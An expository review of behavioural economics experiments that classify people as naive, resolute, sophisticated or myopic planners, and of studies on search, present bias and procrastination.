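Experimenters can tell naive, resolute and sophisticated people apart only when those people's preferences change partway through a problem. Choices between gambles can produce such a change within a few minutes. Suppose a woman would rather have £30 for certain than an 80 per cent chance of £50, but has only a one-in-four chance of getting to choose between them. At the start, her options are a 25 per cent chance of £30 and a 20 per cent chance of £50, and she may well prefer the second. If so, she plans to gamble but wants the certain £30 once she gets to choose. Someone who maximises expected utility cannot have these preferences, because dividing both probabilities by four does not change which option has the higher expected utility.

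Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, used this pattern in a problem that lets the subject leave at the start. The subject can leave with a 25 per cent chance of £31 and £1 otherwise, or go on in the hope of reaching the choice between £30 and the gamble. A naive person with the woman's preferences goes on, intending to gamble, but takes the £30 if she reaches the choice. She ends up with a 25 per cent chance of £30 and nothing otherwise, which is £1 worse than leaving in either case. A resolute person goes on and gambles, while a sophisticated person leaves at the start.

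A single choice is weak evidence of a person's type, because people in such experiments who answer the same question twice give different answers roughly 25 to 35 per cent of the time. Hey and Lotito therefore gave 50 students twelve problems and asked them to bid for the right to play each one. The bids add information because a naive person values a problem by the plan she expects to follow, while a sophisticated person values it by what she will actually do. The researchers fitted a statistical model of each type to each student's 24 answers and assigned the student to the type that fitted best, which classified 25 students as naive, 20 as resolute and 5 as sophisticated.

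The evidence for some of these classifications is weak. Hey and Lotito present one student as a clear case because the naive model fitted best under every set of assumptions they tried. But if the three types were equally likely beforehand, the fit they report implies a probability of about 34 per cent for naive and 33 per cent for each of the others. The student may have been maximising expected utility, in which case there would be no type to identify. When Hey and Lotito counted only the 28 students whose preferences clearly departed from expected utility, they classified 15 as naive, 12 as resolute and one as sophisticated.

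Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, asked 71 people in Rome to divide €40 between two options. A random move picked one option, and the participant lost the money on the other. She then divided what remained between two further options, and a second random move determined which part she kept. Each participant did this 27 times with different stated probabilities. The researchers added a myopic type, who makes the first decision as if it were the last.

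The amounts below are what each type would choose if left has a 60 per cent chance at the first stage and, after left, one of the two further options has an 80 per cent chance. They apply to one attitude to risk, in which people give unlikely outcomes more weight than they would under expected utility theory.

| Type | Puts on left at first | Then puts on the likelier option |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | €20.00 | €13.80 |
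| Naive | €28.88 | €19.93 |
| Resolute | €28.88 | €23.32 |
| Sophisticated | €24.69 | €17.04 |

The naive and resolute types start identically, so only the second decision separates them.

Hey and Panaccione found that the resolute model fitted best for 39 of the 71 people and the sophisticated model for 16. The paper's results list nine of the other 16 people as naive and seven as myopic, but its conclusion reverses these two shares. For 35 of the 71 people, however, no model fitted significantly better than all the others at the 5 per cent level.

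A person can't be classified from her choices if she divides her money in proportion to the probabilities at both stages, for example by putting 60 per cent on an option with a 60 per cent chance. Hey and Panaccione point out that someone who maximises the expected logarithm of her winnings would do this. All four types would make the same allocations if they had this goal, so a person who hadn't looked ahead at all could make the same choices as a resolute person carrying out a plan for both stages.

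### Why the shares disagree

*Dynamic Decision Making under Ambiguity* (Georgalos, 2020) reports almost the opposite result for 58 people who did not know the probabilities. They watched twenty red, blue and yellow balls tumble in a transparent machine and divided tokens between the three colours, knowing that the colour of one ball would determine their payment. They then learned one colour that the ball was not, lost their tokens on that colour, and could move the rest between the other two. Each person did this 60 times, and a computer simulated the draws used to rule out a colour.

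People who dislike unknown probabilities may want to divide their tokens differently after the news. In Georgalos's worked example, a naive person of this kind then moves towards an equal split. A sophisticated one foresees the change, puts more on the least likely colour at the start, and moves in the opposite direction after the news.

Georgalos classified 48 per cent of the subjects as maximising expected utility, 31 per cent as sophisticated, 16 per cent as naive and 5 per cent as resolute. These shares depend on how much better a more complicated model must fit before it replaces expected utility. If a slightly better fit is enough, nobody counts as an expected-utility maximiser and 55 per cent are sophisticated.

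The three studies compare as follows if one counts only the people whose preferences clearly departed from expected utility.

| Study | People | Naive | Resolute | Sophisticated | Myopic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hey and Lotito | 28 | 15 | 12 | 1 | not tested |
| Hey and Panaccione | 35 | 2 | 24 | 7 | 2 |
| Georgalos | 30 | 9 | 3 | 18 | not tested |

Hey and Lotito found more resolute people than they had expected, and suggest that the long preparation may have contributed. Their students had to spend fifteen minutes on each set of four problems and could practise, so they had time to work out a strategy and see that it was worth keeping. But time to think can't be the whole explanation, because Hey and Panaccione found an even larger share of resolute people when they made people wait only 45 seconds before confirming the first decision and 15 before the second.

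The information subjects received in Georgalos's experiment may explain why so few of them were resolute. In the other two experiments, a random move took subjects to the next stage of a problem whose probabilities they already knew. Georgalos's subjects learned something about the ball, and to stay resolute they had to ignore it or revise their beliefs in an unusual way. This doesn't explain why more of them were sophisticated than naive. The experiments also differ in their tasks, their models of preferences and their statistical tests, so these three results don't show which difference matters most.

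Most of Hey and Panaccione's subjects appear to have planned both stages, but two-thirds of the first choices in *Do People Plan?* were made without considering the second. One possible reason for the difference is that the classification can only pick the best-fitting type on its list. None of these studies includes a person who expects to make her later choices at random, although that describes how most people chose in Bone and colleagues' experiment. Another possible reason is that Bone and colleagues chose their amounts so that failing to look ahead would lead to the wrong answer. The allocation problems were not set up this way, so subjects who followed a simple rule of thumb could appear to have planned.

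### Searching as if each search were the last

A myopic person, in Hey and Panaccione's classification, divides the €40 as if she would receive whatever she put on the winning option, without a second random move. This is close to the stopping assumption, but closer to the agent in Lilico's thesis who acts as if the problem ended at its horizon. Myopic people were rare in the experiment, though the method may have misclassified some. When Hey and Panaccione simulated 100 myopic people, they misclassified 17 as naive, 12 as resolute and one as sophisticated.

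Xavier Gabaix, David Laibson and colleagues tested a similar assumption about gathering information in *Costly Information Acquisition* (2006). In their "directed cognition" model, a person chooses each search as if it were her last, and afterwards decides again in the same way. They compared this model with a fully rational one, in which she considers all the searches she might make later. People paid money for information in one experiment and used up limited time in the other.

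The directed cognition model predicted the overall pattern of searches well in both experiments. Looking one stage ahead is often the best rule for deciding when to stop, so this result alone would not count against the rational model. But the directed cognition model also matched people's behaviour better in the cases where the two models make different predictions, which is evidence against the rational model.

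This does not necessarily conflict with the finding that few people in Rome were myopic. Hey and Panaccione's problem had only two stages and four final outcomes, so a person could consider all of it. A search problem may allow many sequences of searches, and working out what one would do after each takes far more effort. A person might reasonably plan both stages of Hey and Panaccione's problem but approach a search problem one search at a time.

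### Predicting one's own effort

In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (2019), Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin had 100 people decide, over seven weeks, how many tedious transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates. The participants also predicted how many they would choose to do when a later date arrived.

People chose fewer tasks when they had to do them immediately, and Augenblick and Rabin estimate a present bias β of about 0.83. The participants' predictions implied that they expected a β close to 1, so on average they were almost completely naive about their present bias.

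A bias of this size makes a person mispredict only fairly close decisions. Suppose finishing a plan takes effort on the day and brings a benefit of 10 later. In advance, she expects to finish if the effort is less than 10, but on the day she finishes only if it is less than 8.3. She will finish as predicted if the effort is 5 and refuse as predicted if it is 12. If it is 9, she puts in whatever starting requires, expecting to finish, and then gives up.

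Freeman (2016), in *Revealing Sophistication and Naïveté from Procrastination*, points out that asking people to predict their own behaviour, as such studies do, may change it, because they have an incentive to be right or because they like to be consistent. That would probably make people look better at predicting than they are, since they would work to meet their forecasts. If so, Augenblick and Rabin's subjects may have been even less aware of their bias than the estimates suggest.

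One alternative is to see who accepts a free commitment device, which a fully naive person would not want. Freeman cites field studies in which 28 and 35 per cent of people accepted one. Those who declined may have been naive, but some may have had no bias to guard against, and others may have wanted to keep their options open, as Strotz suggested.

Freeman proposes inferring people's predictions from when they complete a task, without offering them commitment or asking what they believe. The method compares what a person does before and after gaining an extra opportunity that she doesn't use. Suppose a woman with β = 1/2 has a coupon worth 4 today, 6 tomorrow or 10 the day after, but it may not be valid on all three days.

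| Days on which the coupon is valid | Naive person uses it | Sophisticated person uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Today and tomorrow | today | today |
| Today and the day after tomorrow | the day after tomorrow | the day after tomorrow |
| All three days | tomorrow | today |

With all three days available, the naive person waits for the 10, which is worth 5 to her today. Tomorrow she takes the 6 instead, because the 10 is still worth only 5 to her. If she could use the coupon only today or tomorrow, she would use it today, so adding the last day delays her even though she doesn't wait until then. The sophisticated person knows that she would give in tomorrow, which makes waiting worth only 3 to her, so she uses the coupon today. She would have waited for the last day if tomorrow hadn't been an option.

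Freeman proves that, for tasks a person must do exactly once, an extra opportunity that goes unused can make a naive person finish later but never earlier, and a sophisticated person finish earlier but never later. The result doesn't depend on a particular formula for discounting. In one of Freeman's examples, a professor extends a deadline from the start of the exam period to the end. A naive student expects to use the extra time well and starts later. A more sophisticated student foresees that if she delays, she will end up doing the work just before an important exam, so she may finish sooner than she would have without the extension.

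A person who partly understands her bias will look like one type or the other, depending on the amounts. In the coupon example, the dividing line is an expected β of 0.6. Changing the last value from 10 to 8 moves the line to 0.75, but it also lowers the value of waiting today to 4, which is only just enough to tempt her. Several such problems could therefore narrow down the β she expects. Each comparison needs choices from the same person under at least two sets of dates, or from similar groups of people who face different sets. If people answer repeated questions as inconsistently as Hey and Lotito report, one reversal would be weak evidence of a person's type, and a researcher would need to see the pattern several times.
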